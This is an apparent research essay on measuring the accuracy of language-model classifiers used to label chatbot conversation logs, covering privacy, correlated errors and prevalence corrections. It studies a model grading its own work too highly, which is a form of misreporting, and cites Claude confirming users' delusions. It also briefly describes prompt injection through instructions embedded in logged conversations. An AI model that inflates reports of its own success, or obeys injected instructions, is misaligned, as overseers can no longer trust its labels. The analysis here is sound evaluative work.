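Users can download their own ChatGPT histories and give them to researchers, as the participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four-country study did. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. These conversations come from the product that OpenAI studies and from its normal interface, so they match the private logs more closely than WildChat does. The researchers could also read the conversations, and they validated each classifier against human labels.

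The donors were willing to share their chat histories for money, which may make them unusual. About two-thirds were men, and a smaller share had salaried office jobs than in the general population. Error rates measured on their conversations would transfer poorly to, for example, lawyers who use ChatGPT at work. Donors may also have deleted embarrassing conversations before sharing their histories.

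Heavy users supplied most of the conversations. The median donor had 60, so the less active half of the donors supplied at most 19% of the total. A validation that draws conversations at random would mostly test the classifier on a few hundred people. Drawing a handful of conversations from each donor would fix this.

Researchers could also make more use of donors by asking them to label some of their own recent messages. A donor knows whether a request to summarize a chapter came from a teacher or a student, while an annotator has to guess. As long as donors remember what they were doing, they would give better reference labels for work, intent and satisfaction than outside annotators could.

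Linked surveys can partly validate labels without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to labels on their sessions. The comparison can reveal a mismatch but often can't explain it. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation, that managers use Claude for other things, is plausible, but a classifier that labeled managers' emails as clerical work would produce the same gap.

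Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT usage to occupation records that an outside vendor held for about 130,000 users. The researchers could request only totals for groups of at least 100. They found that educated users in well-paid professional jobs used ChatGPT more for work, as one would expect if the work labels are roughly right. This tests whether the labels rank groups correctly, but not whether they give the right amount of work use for each group.

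Privacy rules limit how detailed such links can be. Anthropic's terms for its interview studies allow it to combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of their usage. A summary can show that someone who reports using Claude mainly for work has mostly work labels, but it can't show which labels are wrong.

### Differential privacy

If the obstacle is that results might reveal something about a user, a mathematical guarantee could allow companies to release more of them. The standard guarantee is *differential privacy*. It limits how much the output of an analysis can depend on any one record, which it achieves by adding random noise. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one conversation, *M* the analysis, and *E* any set of possible results. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

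Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, someone who sees the results can learn almost nothing about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

*Urania*, a system from Google researchers, applies this to a pipeline like Clio's. It finds cluster centers with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and drops clusters that fall below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three noisy steps.

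The guarantee covers single conversations. For someone with ten conversations in the data, the ε that bounds what the results can reveal is ten times as large. If ε is 1 for one conversation, the factor e^ε rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000 for ten, which is hardly a limit. Protecting whole users would require more noise or a cap on how many conversations each user contributes.

Noise has little effect on large counts. With ε = 1 for the cluster sizes, its standard deviation is about 1.4 conversations, which is negligible in a cluster of 10,000. The method loses more information about rare topics, because small clusters disappear, and in detailed descriptions, because they can only use words from the keyword list. If researchers build that list from public conversations, the transfer problem returns, since a topic that is common in the private logs but rare in public ones may have no suitable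 keyword. *Urania* therefore includes a version in which the model suggests extra keywords from private conversations, and keeps only those that pass another private selection step.

Privacy protections don't make the labels more accurate. The evaluation in *Urania* uses the output of a simplified, non-private version of Clio as its reference, so it measures how much the privacy protections change the results. If both systems misread the same conversations in the same way, the evaluation will count their shared errors as correct.

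### Access for outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's report on the pilot, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), describes it as probably the first of its kind. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's appendix, the partners first reviewed data from WildChat and could revise their settings before the full run. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final settings.

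This let outsiders choose the questions and spot obvious failures on text they could read. They couldn't check labels against the private conversations, so they relied on WildChat to check them, as OpenAI's researchers did. Wider access may also raise privacy objections. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections without a formal guarantee can leak private information, and that the privacy audit of Anthropic's pilot didn't rule this out.

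An audit of the labels could be much smaller than these studies. An outside reviewer could read 500 random conversations inside the company's secure environment, label them without seeing the classifier's answers, and take away only the four counts that compare the two sets of labels. Differentially private noise with ε = 1 would typically change each count by one or two, or less than half a percentage point of the sample. The noise would protect users' privacy from anyone who saw the published counts, but not from the reviewer, so the company would still need users' permission to let the reviewer read their conversations.

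## Systematic errors of model classifiers, and why agreement among models does not remove them

Accepting only the labels on which repeated runs of a classifier, or several models, agree removes some errors, but not the systematic errors that the runs or models share. Researchers may be tempted to rely on such agreement when no one is allowed to read the logs, because human labels are then scarce.

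Suppose a user asks for help with a quarterly sales report, and a classifier labels the message as work on nine runs out of ten. The odd run is a *random slip*, and a majority vote removes it. Now suppose the same classifier labels every message about a budget spreadsheet as work, including one from a couple planning their wedding. This is a *systematic error*. It recurs on the same kind of text, so all ten runs give the same wrong label. (Xu and colleagues use the words differently. They call errors that come from an ambiguous task systematic, and a model's own errors random.)

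### Cue words and prompt wording

Classifiers sometimes assign a category because a text contains words that usually go with it, even when the category doesn't apply. *BAIT* (2026) tested how well models could find passages in news articles that were likely to trigger cognitive biases in readers. The models did especially badly on three biases with obvious cues, such as authority bias, the tendency to believe a claim because of who made it. Only 9.2% of the passages they marked for these three matched a passage that people had marked for the same bias, compared with 26.9% for the other six. Many of the wrong passages contained the cue without the bias. Among passages that models marked for authority bias and no annotator marked for anything, 59% contained an authority term, compared with 26% of random text. In chatbot logs, the same kind of error could lead a classifier to label a short story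 about a surgeon as a health conversation.

Models also infer too much. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reviewed 104 apparent false positives from automatic labeling of biomedical text. In 57% of them, the model had inferred a broader claim from partial evidence. A trigger word explained another 11%, and in 17% the model was right and the reference labels were incomplete. A usage classifier that overinfers in this way might treat any mention of a deadline as a sign of paid work.

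Reading a category name too literally can make a model undercount the category. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested a model called Jev that is given only the names of the labels. It applied "Incitement to Violence" to 85 posts, while the reference labels applied it to 150, because the annotators had followed a rule that the name doesn't convey. Jev therefore found at most 57% of the category. Adding the rule to the prompt could fix this error, which would remain if Jev were simply run again.

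Rephrasing a prompt can change the results even when its meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could have been chance. Repeated runs with the same wording can't reveal such effects.

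The order of the categories may also affect which label a model chooses. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored options near the start of a list. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the categories and relabeling the same messages.

### When no category fits

Language models seem to choose "none of the above" too rarely on exam questions. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that 28 models scored 0.738 on average on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but only 0.350 when "none of the above" was the right answer. If classifiers behave the same way, they will assign named topics to messages that don't fit any of them.

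But the evidence from labeling is mixed. According to *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), GPT and Grok models labeled far too many Bengali social media posts "Other" when people had chosen categories such as technology or education. OpenAI's topic classifier also overused its Other/Unknown group. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that models can use such categories too often, too rarely, or both, if the prompt doesn't state exactly when to choose them. Finding the direction of the error therefore requires validating the particular prompt.

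Models can also confuse one escape option with another. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) tested whether models recognize ableist language about autistic people, and some models seemed to use "unrelated or needs more context" and "not ableist" interchangeably. In a usage study, this confusion would make it hard to tell how many messages were unclear and how many didn't belong to the category.

### Sensitive topics

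One might expect models to avoid unpleasant labels, and some do. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, compared three small open models on tweets that people had already labeled. On 500 tweets, 43% of them hateful, the models made very different errors:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labeled hateful | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
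| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's measured share is exactly right only because its two kinds of error happened to cancel. If the true share were 5% and the error rates were the same, the measured share would be about 26%. On a separate test for offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets.

For tweets about abortion, all three models erred in the same direction. People had labeled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but the models labeled only 28% to 44% that way and labeled too many as neutral. Averaging the three models' estimates would still give only 39%. Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labeling function, and one that let the model reason first. None of these prompts fixed the errors across all models and tasks.

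These models have only 7 billion parameters, and newer ones may do much better. But the results show that researchers can't assume that a model will undercount sensitive content, or that several models will err in different directions.

### Commands inside the conversation

Much of the text in chatbot logs consists of instructions to a language model, which tweets rarely contain. A user might write "answer only with yes or no", or paste in a prompt that begins "You are a classifier". The model labeling the conversation receives these instructions together with its own and may follow the user's instead. Planting such text on purpose is called *prompt injection*, but here users can cause the same error by accident.

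Software can easily catch an answer that isn't one of the permitted labels. A valid but wrong label is much harder to notice, and repeated runs may well reproduce it. How much this affects published usage figures is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by adding harmless commands to conversations they have already labeled and counting how many labels change.

### When a model grades its own work

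Anthropic uses Claude to label conversations with Claude. This is unlikely to matter much for topic labels, which don't depend on whether Claude's answer was good, but it matters more when the label grades Claude's answer.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether it had completed each task successfully. By Claude's judgment, the success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers validated the new classifiers for Claude.ai against a human's ratings of a small set of conversations on which users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They mainly tested for "directional accuracy", such as whether tasks with higher complexity scores tend to be more complex.

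A classifier can pass that test and still give the wrong percentage. Suppose Claude recognizes 90% of its successes. If it also counts 30% of its failures as successes, a measured rate of 67% means the true rate is about 62%. If it counts half of its failures as successes, the true rate is about 43%.

The gap between Claude.ai and the API is also hard to interpret. Appel and colleagues suggest that longer conversations let users correct Claude and reach a solution. But the classifier received whole conversations from Claude.ai and only single exchanges from the API, so it had less evidence about how the API tasks turned out.

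Several studies have tested whether models rate their own output too highly, a bias called *self-preference*. Because a model's output may deserve a high rating, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference rating from the rating that a model gives its own answers. It finds some self-preference in models both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models graded answers against written criteria, which is closer to labeling. Self-preference was stronger when a model recognized an answer as its own, especially on a programming benchmark.

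These findings make it plausible that Claude's self-rated success is too high, but they don't show by how much. They concern grades on benchmark answers, so they aren't evidence that Claude mislabels the topics of its own conversations. A model can also overrate its work without self-preference. If it overlooked a bug when writing code, it may overlook the same bug when grading that code. A grader from another company would avoid self-preference but might miss the bug too.

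### Running one model ten times

Repeated runs seem attractive partly because a statistical method can turn them into error rates without any human labels. A *latent class model* treats the true label as unknown and infers the prevalence and the error rates from patterns of agreement. Let θ be the prevalence, ε₀ the false-positive rate and ε₁ the share of true members that the classifier misses. If a classifier labels each message *N* times, the standard model assumes that the number of "yes" answers, *k*, follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

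*k* ~ (1 − θ) × Binomial(*N*, ε₀) + θ × Binomial(*N*, 1 − ε₁)

With ten runs, a false-positive rate (ε₀) of 10% and a false-negative rate (ε₁) of 20%, non-members would typically get about one "yes" and members about eight. A chart of the counts would have two humps, and researchers could estimate the prevalence from their sizes and the error rates from their positions.

This only works if the runs are independent *given the true label*. Among messages that truly aren't about work, for example, a wrong answer on one run mustn't make a wrong answer on the next more likely. Systematic errors violate this assumption. If the classifier labels the wedding budget as work ten times out of ten, the latent class model will count it as a clear case of work.

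In the revised version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a paper they first released in October 2025, Zhang and Martinez tested the assumption on 250 answers to reasoning questions. Seven open models judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. The researchers then calculated how many independent runs the ten were worth:

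effective number of runs = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item, among items with the same true label. On the dataset in which half of the answers were correct, ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent runs. The largest model had a ρ of about 0.72 with the standard prompt, so ten of its runs were equivalent to 1.34 independent runs, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.39.

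Zhang and Martinez fitted the standard latent class model to 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (ε₀) never contained the value based on human labels. It also underestimated the total error rate, ε₀ + ε₁, in all 42 cases, by a median of 0.31. Many items got either no "yes" answers or ten, which is what an almost perfect classifier would produce if its runs were independent, as the latent class model assumes.

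The alternative model gives each item its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution, so all ten runs can be wrong about the same misleading item. This *beta-binomial* model has one extra quantity to estimate, ρ, and generally needs at least five runs per item. Its intervals contained the human-based false acceptance rate 90% of the time on the balanced dataset, but only 57% of the time on a harder dataset.

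Much of this improvement comes from wider intervals. On the balanced dataset, the average interval for the false acceptance rate was 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the standard model. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they are often too wide to be useful.

The accuracy of the estimates also depended on how much more often a model output "yes" for correct answers than for incorrect ones. When the gap was above 80 percentage points, the estimated prevalence was off by about 3 points on average. When it was below 20, the average error was 34 points. Even with this method, researchers need some human labels to measure the gap. The exact figures may not apply to conversation labels, because checking an answer against a reference is a different task from labeling a conversation.

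### Using several models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though they might seem more independent than ten runs of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

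A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A similar pattern appears in the labelling of YouTube comments, a task closer to labelling conversations than forecasting or answering legal questions is. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) used 20 combinations of model and prompt to label whether 2,459 comments were "rational". Most combinations matched the human label about 85% of the time. All 20 matched it on about 20% of comments, compared with the roughly 4% expected if their errors had been independent (0.85²⁰). At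 least 13 matched it on only about 80% of comments, whereas with independent errors at least 13 would have matched it on nearly all of them. The combinations tended to depart from the human labels on the same comments.

It is less certain that those departures are mistakes, because "rational" is a difficult concept and the models' labels may reflect a shared definition that differs from people's but is defensible. Either way, the models' agreement with one another clearly wasn't evidence that their labels matched people's.

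### Three models with the same blind spot

A small example shows why a shared mistake is hard to detect. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 messages are about work, but 1,000 of those are requests such as "make this sound nicer" that show no sign of a job. Three models treat these 1,000 exactly like messages that aren't about work. On all other messages, each model is right 90% of the time, and the models' mistakes are independent.

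The second column below shows how many messages get each number of "work" labels. The last two show how many of those messages are truly about work, first in this example and then in an alternative where the 1,000 terse requests really aren't about work:

| Models that answer "work" | Messages | Truly work, with the shared mistake | Truly work, in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,466 | 1,459 | 1,458 |
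| 2 | 702 | 513 | 486 |
| 1 | 1,998 | 297 | 54 |
| 0 | 5,834 | 731 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The models' labels are the same in both cases, so no analysis of those labels can show whether the prevalence is 30% or 20%. A latent class model that assumes independence would fit the data perfectly and estimate a prevalence of 20% and a sensitivity of 90%. In the first case, where the prevalence is 30%, the models' true sensitivity is only 63%.

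Voting makes the estimate worse here. Each model alone labels 26% of messages as work, while a majority vote gives 21.7%, further from the true 30%. The vote removes many false positives that had partly offset the missed requests, but it can't recover the requests that all three models missed.

### A range for the prevalence

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) ask what we can learn from labels when the models' errors may be related in any way. *Partial identification* means that the data narrow a quantity to a range instead of a single value. With no information about accuracy, the range for prevalence is 0% to 100%, because the labels could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that conversations in the category get at least as many "yes" answers as those outside it doesn't narrow the range, since the two groups could still get equally many.

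*Calibration* narrows the range. Suppose researchers know from human labels that a classifier's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. If its measured share is *w*, the prevalence θ must satisfy:

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ θ ≤ *w* / *a*

The upper limit holds because the classifier finds at least a share *a* of the true members, so *w* can't be smaller than *a*θ. The lower limit holds because it wrongly labels at most a share 1 − *b* of the non-members. In the example above, each model has a measured share of 26%. If a validation shows that sensitivity is at least 60% and specificity at least 88%, the prevalence must be between 16% and 43%. That range is wide, but it includes the true 30%. If the researchers instead used the latent class estimate of 90% for both, they would get a range of 18% to 29%, which excludes it. (With a random sample of human labels from the same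 traffic, they could also correct the estimate itself.)

Chen and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 chatbot responses labeled by GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. Using each model's measured sensitivity and specificity, the researchers estimated that between 49.7% and 70.7% were toxic. Allowing for uncertainty in the calibration widened the range to 46.8–74.4%.

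Recording only how many models labeled a response toxic, and not which ones, gave a much wider range of 34.8% to 73.1%. GPT-4 found 80% of the toxic responses and Claude 2 only 35%, so the same label was different evidence depending on which model gave it. Researchers who use several models should therefore store each model's label separately. But adding the two weaker models didn't narrow the range, since GPT-4's labels alone gave the same 49.7% to 70.7% as the separate labels from all three models.

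## How labeling errors change a reported share

Researchers can calculate the prevalence exactly if they know a classifier's exact sensitivity and specificity, but can only narrow it to a range if they know just the minimum values of each. The calculation also shows why a classifier that works well for common topics can be badly wrong about rare behavior.

### From prevalence to measured share

Let *p* be the prevalence of a category, *s* the classifier's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. True members make up a share *p* of all conversations, and the classifier finds a fraction *s* of them. Non-members make up the other 1 − *p*, and the classifier wrongly labels a fraction *f* of those. The measured share *m* is the sum:

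*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Take the earlier health classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its measured share depends on the prevalence as follows:

| Prevalence | Health conversations it finds | Others it wrongly adds | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
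| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |

At a prevalence of 20%, the classifier misses as many conversations as it wrongly adds, so the measured share is correct. In general, the two errors cancel when (1 − *s*) × *p* equals *f* × (1 − *p*), which happens at:

*p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

Below that point the measured share is too high, and above it the measured share is too low.

### Working backwards

Solving the first equation for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

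*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a measured share of 12.5%, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, the true prevalence.

The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. If *s* is 30% and *f* is 25%, a measured share of 27% implies a prevalence of 40%, and a measured share of 28% implies 60%. If *s* equals *f*, the classifier applies the label to members and non-members at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about prevalence.

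The formula can also give a negative share, which is impossible. If the health classifier had a measured share of 4%, the corrected share would be −1.3%. Either the measured share was low by chance, or the true false-positive rate on this traffic is below 5%. Researchers can report such a result as zero, but it doesn't show that the behavior never occurs.

Researchers usually estimate *s* and *f* from a small validation, and the interval for *p* has to reflect that. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give an approximate formula for the variance, the square of the standard error:

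Var(*p*) ≈ [Var(*m*) + *p*² × Var(*s*) + (1 − *p*)² × Var(*f*)] / (*s* − *f*)²

Suppose the health classifier labels 1.1 million conversations, and researchers estimate its error rates from 1,000 human-labeled conversations, 100 of them about health. The corrected estimate is then 10%, plus or minus 2.0 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 1,000 human labels.

With the same mix of conversations but only 149 human labels (the number OpenAI used), the margin of error grows to about 5.2 points. The correction would then remove a bias of 2.5 points but introduce a standard error of 2.6 points, so on average it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the truth. Its interval would still reflect the uncertainty better than the uncorrected 12.5% plus or minus 0.06 points.

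*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) shows how wide corrected intervals can get in practice. It measures how often 17 language models give authoritarian answers. In one test, the models wrote open answers to statements from psychological questionnaires, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if three other models all judged it so. The researchers then applied the same correction, which they call *adjusted count*. They computed intervals by repeatedly resampling both the answers and the human-labeled examples used to estimate the error rates.

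For a model called EuroLLM, the corrected share was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 33.0% to 100%. The interval may be this wide partly because the unanimity rule, which keeps false positives low, probably lowers sensitivity too. A small gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate (*s* − *f*) magnifies all the other uncertainty.

The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* are accurate for the traffic being corrected. Error rates measured on a substitute corpus may not be, and if the rates differ between groups of users, each group needs its own correction.

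### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, researchers need to know which wrong label the classifier chooses as well as how often it is wrong. A *confusion matrix* records this. In the following invented example, each row shows how the classifier labels messages that truly belong to one topic:

| True topic | Labeled Practical Guidance | Labeled Seeking Information | Labeled something else |
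|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Seeking Information | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Everything else | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The measured share of a topic is the sum of its column, with each row weighted by the prevalence of that row's topic. For Practical Guidance:

*m*(guidance) = 0.90 × *p*(guidance) + 0.20 × *p*(information) + 0.05 × *p*(else)

Each topic has one such equation, and researchers can solve the equations together for the true shares. OpenAI's measured shares were about 29% for Practical Guidance and 24% for Seeking Information. With the invented error rates, the true shares would be about 23% and 27%, which reverses the ranking. The combined share of the two topics changes much less, from 53% to about 51%.

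These error rates are made up, although the errors run in the same direction as those Chatterji and colleagues found on their test messages. Measuring the real rates would take far more than 149 labeled messages, because a matrix for seven topics contains 42 separate error rates and one for OpenAI's 24 narrower categories contains 552. The calculation also becomes unstable when two rows are nearly alike, because the classifier then barely distinguishes those topics.

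### Why false positives dominate rare categories

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. They face the same problem as studies of chatbot conversations, because a language model labels their sample and violations are rare. In their main example, the true prevalence is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The measured share is then 0.19%, which is 90% too high.

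The same classifier would do well on a common category:

| Prevalence | Measured share | Error relative to the truth | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | −9% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.00% | about 0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% | 8% |

As the behavior becomes rarer, its measured share approaches the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured share would still be 0.1% if the behavior disappeared completely.

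Low sensitivity distorts the measured share less, because a classifier can't miss more cases than exist. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% in the 0.1% row, the measured share would be 50% too high instead of 90% too high. The estimate would improve even though the classifier got worse, because the additional misses would offset more of the false positives.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single professional reviewer's. The reviewer's rate was therefore at least 2.7%. The test set may have contained many borderline cases, so the rate on ordinary content could be much lower.

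Pinterest's team chooses prompts that keep false positives as low as possible without losing too much sensitivity. It normally publishes the uncorrected share, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share. The team also treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts check the items that contributed most to it. These items are usually borderline and rarely harmless, so an inflated figure may still indicate a real problem.

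### The rule of three

Validations often find no false positives for a rare category, but a small test would often find none even if the false-positive rate were too high to ignore. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* non-members, the 95% upper limit for its false-positive rate *f* is about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* holds because the chance of labeling all *n* correctly is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*.

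If the classifier made no errors on the 149 test messages from other categories, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 2.0%. Chatterji and colleagues report that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, so even a perfect result on a test this small wouldn't rule out that all the labels behind the 1.9% were wrong. That is very unlikely, since the classifier seemed to underuse the broader topic that contains this category.

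Such a test would add no information about the false-positive rate, because false positives are part of the measured share, and a measured share of 1.9% already implies that *f* can't be much above 1.9%. A useful test has to show that *f* is well below the measured share. To show that false positives make up at most half of a measured share of 0.1%, researchers would need about 6,000 non-members labeled without a single mistake. For OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, they would need about 60,000.

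### Two-stage screening and disempowerment

Researchers who look for rare behavior often run a cheap classifier, the *screen*, on every conversation and a more expensive one on those that pass. A conversation counts only if it gets through both, so the error rates multiply:

*s* = *s*(screen) × *s*(main)

*f* = *f*(screen) × *f*(main)

Suppose the screen passes 90% of members and 7% of non-members, and the main classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on the conversations that pass. Together they have a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.07%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the measured share would be 0.15%, compared with 1.09% for the main classifier alone.

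In practice the improvement is probably smaller. The main classifier is more likely to mislabel a conversation that the screen has also mislabeled, especially if similar models do both jobs.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Who's in Charge?* to study how Claude might disempower its users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgments for them or taking over personal decisions. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and passed 110,233 to Claude Opus 4.5, which rated them on several scales from "none" to "severe".

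Severe potential for reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusional belief, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Actualized reality distortion, in which a user seemed to adopt a false belief and act on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Actualized action distortion, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written, appeared in 0.018%. The narrow intervals reflect only sampling error.

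To validate the severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The researchers drew the conversations from English ones with user feedback and oversampled those that an initial classifier had rated severe. Oversampling is useful for testing severe cases, but agreement on such a set doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly chooses "severe" in ordinary traffic, and the paper reports no false-positive rate.

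The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of those conversations, the errors alone would produce the whole figure. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out. Even if all 50 were non-severe and Opus made no mistakes on them, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 6%.

Agreement within one level doesn't help here either, because it counts a severe rating of a moderate case as a success. The paper's cluster analysis covers 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If about 6,000 were truly moderate and Opus rated a tenth of them severe, those 600 or so would make up more than half of the severe total. The conversations would still be worrying, but the severe share would be wrong.

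The study contains evidence of false positives on one of its scales, which measures whether users treat Claude as an authority over them. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was the reverse, in which users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this as a classifier error.

The classifiers for actualized harm had even less validation. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the output matched their own judgment on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many false detections when they searched for those examples. This is good evidence that the false-positive rate is low, but it needs to be low compared with 0.048%. These classifiers ran only on conversations with moderate or severe potential. If there were 7,200 of those for reality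 distortion, the roughly 720 detections are 10% of them, so a 10% false-positive rate at this last step could account for all the detections.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that their figures for actualized harm are probably a lower bound, because many users never return to say that they regret something. But that argument covers only missed cases, and the figures are a lower bound only if the classifiers missed more cases than they wrongly counted.

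The claim that severe potential for reality distortion is rare is easier to defend. Whatever the false-positive rate, the prevalence can't exceed *m*/*s*, the measured share divided by the overall sensitivity, so it is below one in a thousand if the sensitivity is at least 76%. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screen kept about 88% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If that figure applies here, Opus would need to identify at least 86% of the severe cases that pass the screen to reach 76% overall. No human labels in the paper establish that it does, since the test of the screen used Opus's own ratings as the reference.

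Sharma and colleagues say their approach gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The same caution applies to their estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Checking the flagged conversations would be the cheapest way to improve these figures. If people read a random 200 of the 1,140, they could measure precision to within about 7 percentage points. Multiplying precision by the measured share gives the share of conversations that the classifier flagged correctly, and dividing by sensitivity gives the prevalence:

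*p* = *m* × precision / *s*

With a precision of 60%, the correctly flagged conversations would make up 0.046% of the total. If the classifier's sensitivity were 80%, those would be 80% of the true cases, and the prevalence would be 0.057%. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, can also correct the estimate by combining a small set of human labels with the classifier's output. Both this method and the correction for precision and sensitivity require someone to read private conversations.

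### Affective use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also used two levels of classifiers to analyze over 3 million conversations for emotional cues. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. If they flagged at least one relevant theme, narrower classifiers checked for specific behavior, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Otherwise the pipeline recorded the behavior as absent, even if the broad classifiers had missed a relevant theme.

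The main analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most classifiers gave positive labels to few or none of most users' conversations, often less than 1%. The top tenth of users had positive labels regularly, and a few had them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use.

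The researchers validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples" but published no sensitivity or false-positive rate, so readers can't correct the reported shares for labeling errors. A user with positive labels in 0.5% of conversations may have had no emotional conversations, because a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce the same figure. For errors alone to explain a user at 50%, the classifier would have to mislabel half of that person's conversations. This could happen if someone always writes in a style that confuses the classifier, but it is much less likely to explain the whole group of users with high shares. The finding that emotional use is concentrated is therefore better supported than any of the exact percentages.

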